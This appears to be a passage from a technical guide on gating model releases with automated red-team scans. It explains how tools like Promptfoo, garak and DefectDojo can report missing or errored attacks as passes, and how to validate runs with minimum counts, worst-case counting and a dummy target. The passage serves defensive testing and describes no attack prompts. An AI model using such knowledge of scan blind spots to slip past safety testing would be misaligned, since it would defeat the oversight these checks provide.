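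The scheduled scan must request new responses from the model. Promptfoo can reuse saved responses for a day or more to reduce costs, which is fine for a quick check. But a nightly scan with the cache on could report results from the previous day's model. The `--no-cache` option prevents this.

Newly written attacks should stay out of the nightly success rate, because they would change the test every week. The team can add the successful ones when it publishes the next version of its prompt set and measures a new baseline.

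### When results are missing

A scan that never ran can look like one that found no problems. DefectDojo, a platform that collects findings from many security tools, imports successful attacks as high-severity findings, unclear results as low and errors as "Info", the lowest level, according to its *PyRIT* guide. It leaves out every attack that the target resisted. That makes sense for a list of problems to fix, but an empty list can mean either that the target resisted every attack or that the scan never started.

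DefectDojo reads only garak's list of hits, and its *Promptfoo (LLM eval & red-teaming)* page describes an import that keeps only failed tests. DefectDojo's *Avoiding Excess Duplicates* explains that repeated imports can mark old findings as fixed when they don't appear in the new report. An expired API key could therefore produce an empty report whose import closes every open finding.

Some tools also record errors misleadingly. Strands Agents excludes attacks that ended in an error from the success rate, but sets their `passed` field to "True". A script that counts passes would count these errors as successful defences, so it has to read the `state` field instead.

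The gate should therefore first check that the test worked by comparing the identifiers of the scored prompts with the list of 200 expected ones. In garak's report, an attempt has status 0 if the prompt never reached the target, 1 if it got a response but no score, and 2 if it got both. Status 2 alone doesn't show that the response was judged, because garak separately counts responses that a scorer couldn't judge.

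Microsoft's RAMPART similarly reports separate counts of tests that passed, failed, were undetermined or failed to run. Inspect can give a reason for a missing or bad score, and UK AISI distinguishes `grader_failed`, a fault in the judge, from `invalid_response_format`, a fault in the target's answer.

A minimum of 190 scored prompts out of 200 is reasonable. If the true success rate is 10%, a gate set at 17 successes catches it 72% of the time with 190 results, but only 9% of the time with 120. A run below the minimum is invalid and the release has to wait, whatever the success rate.

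Above the minimum, the script can count every missing result as a successful attack. With nine successes and five missing results, the worst case is 14, so the release can pass. With 13 successes and five missing, the worst case is 18, and the team should rerun only the five missing prompts. This caution is useful because results are often not missing at random. For example, a long attack that is slowly succeeding is more likely to hit a time limit than one that the target refuses at once.

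Counting results doesn't reveal a scorer that marks everything as safe. To catch that, the pipeline can start each scan with a dummy target that returns ten known harmful responses and ten known refusals. The scan stops unless the scanner reports exactly the ten hits it reported when the team set up the test. The pipeline should send results to DefectDojo only after all these checks pass, so that a broken scan can't close a finding that hasn't been fixed.
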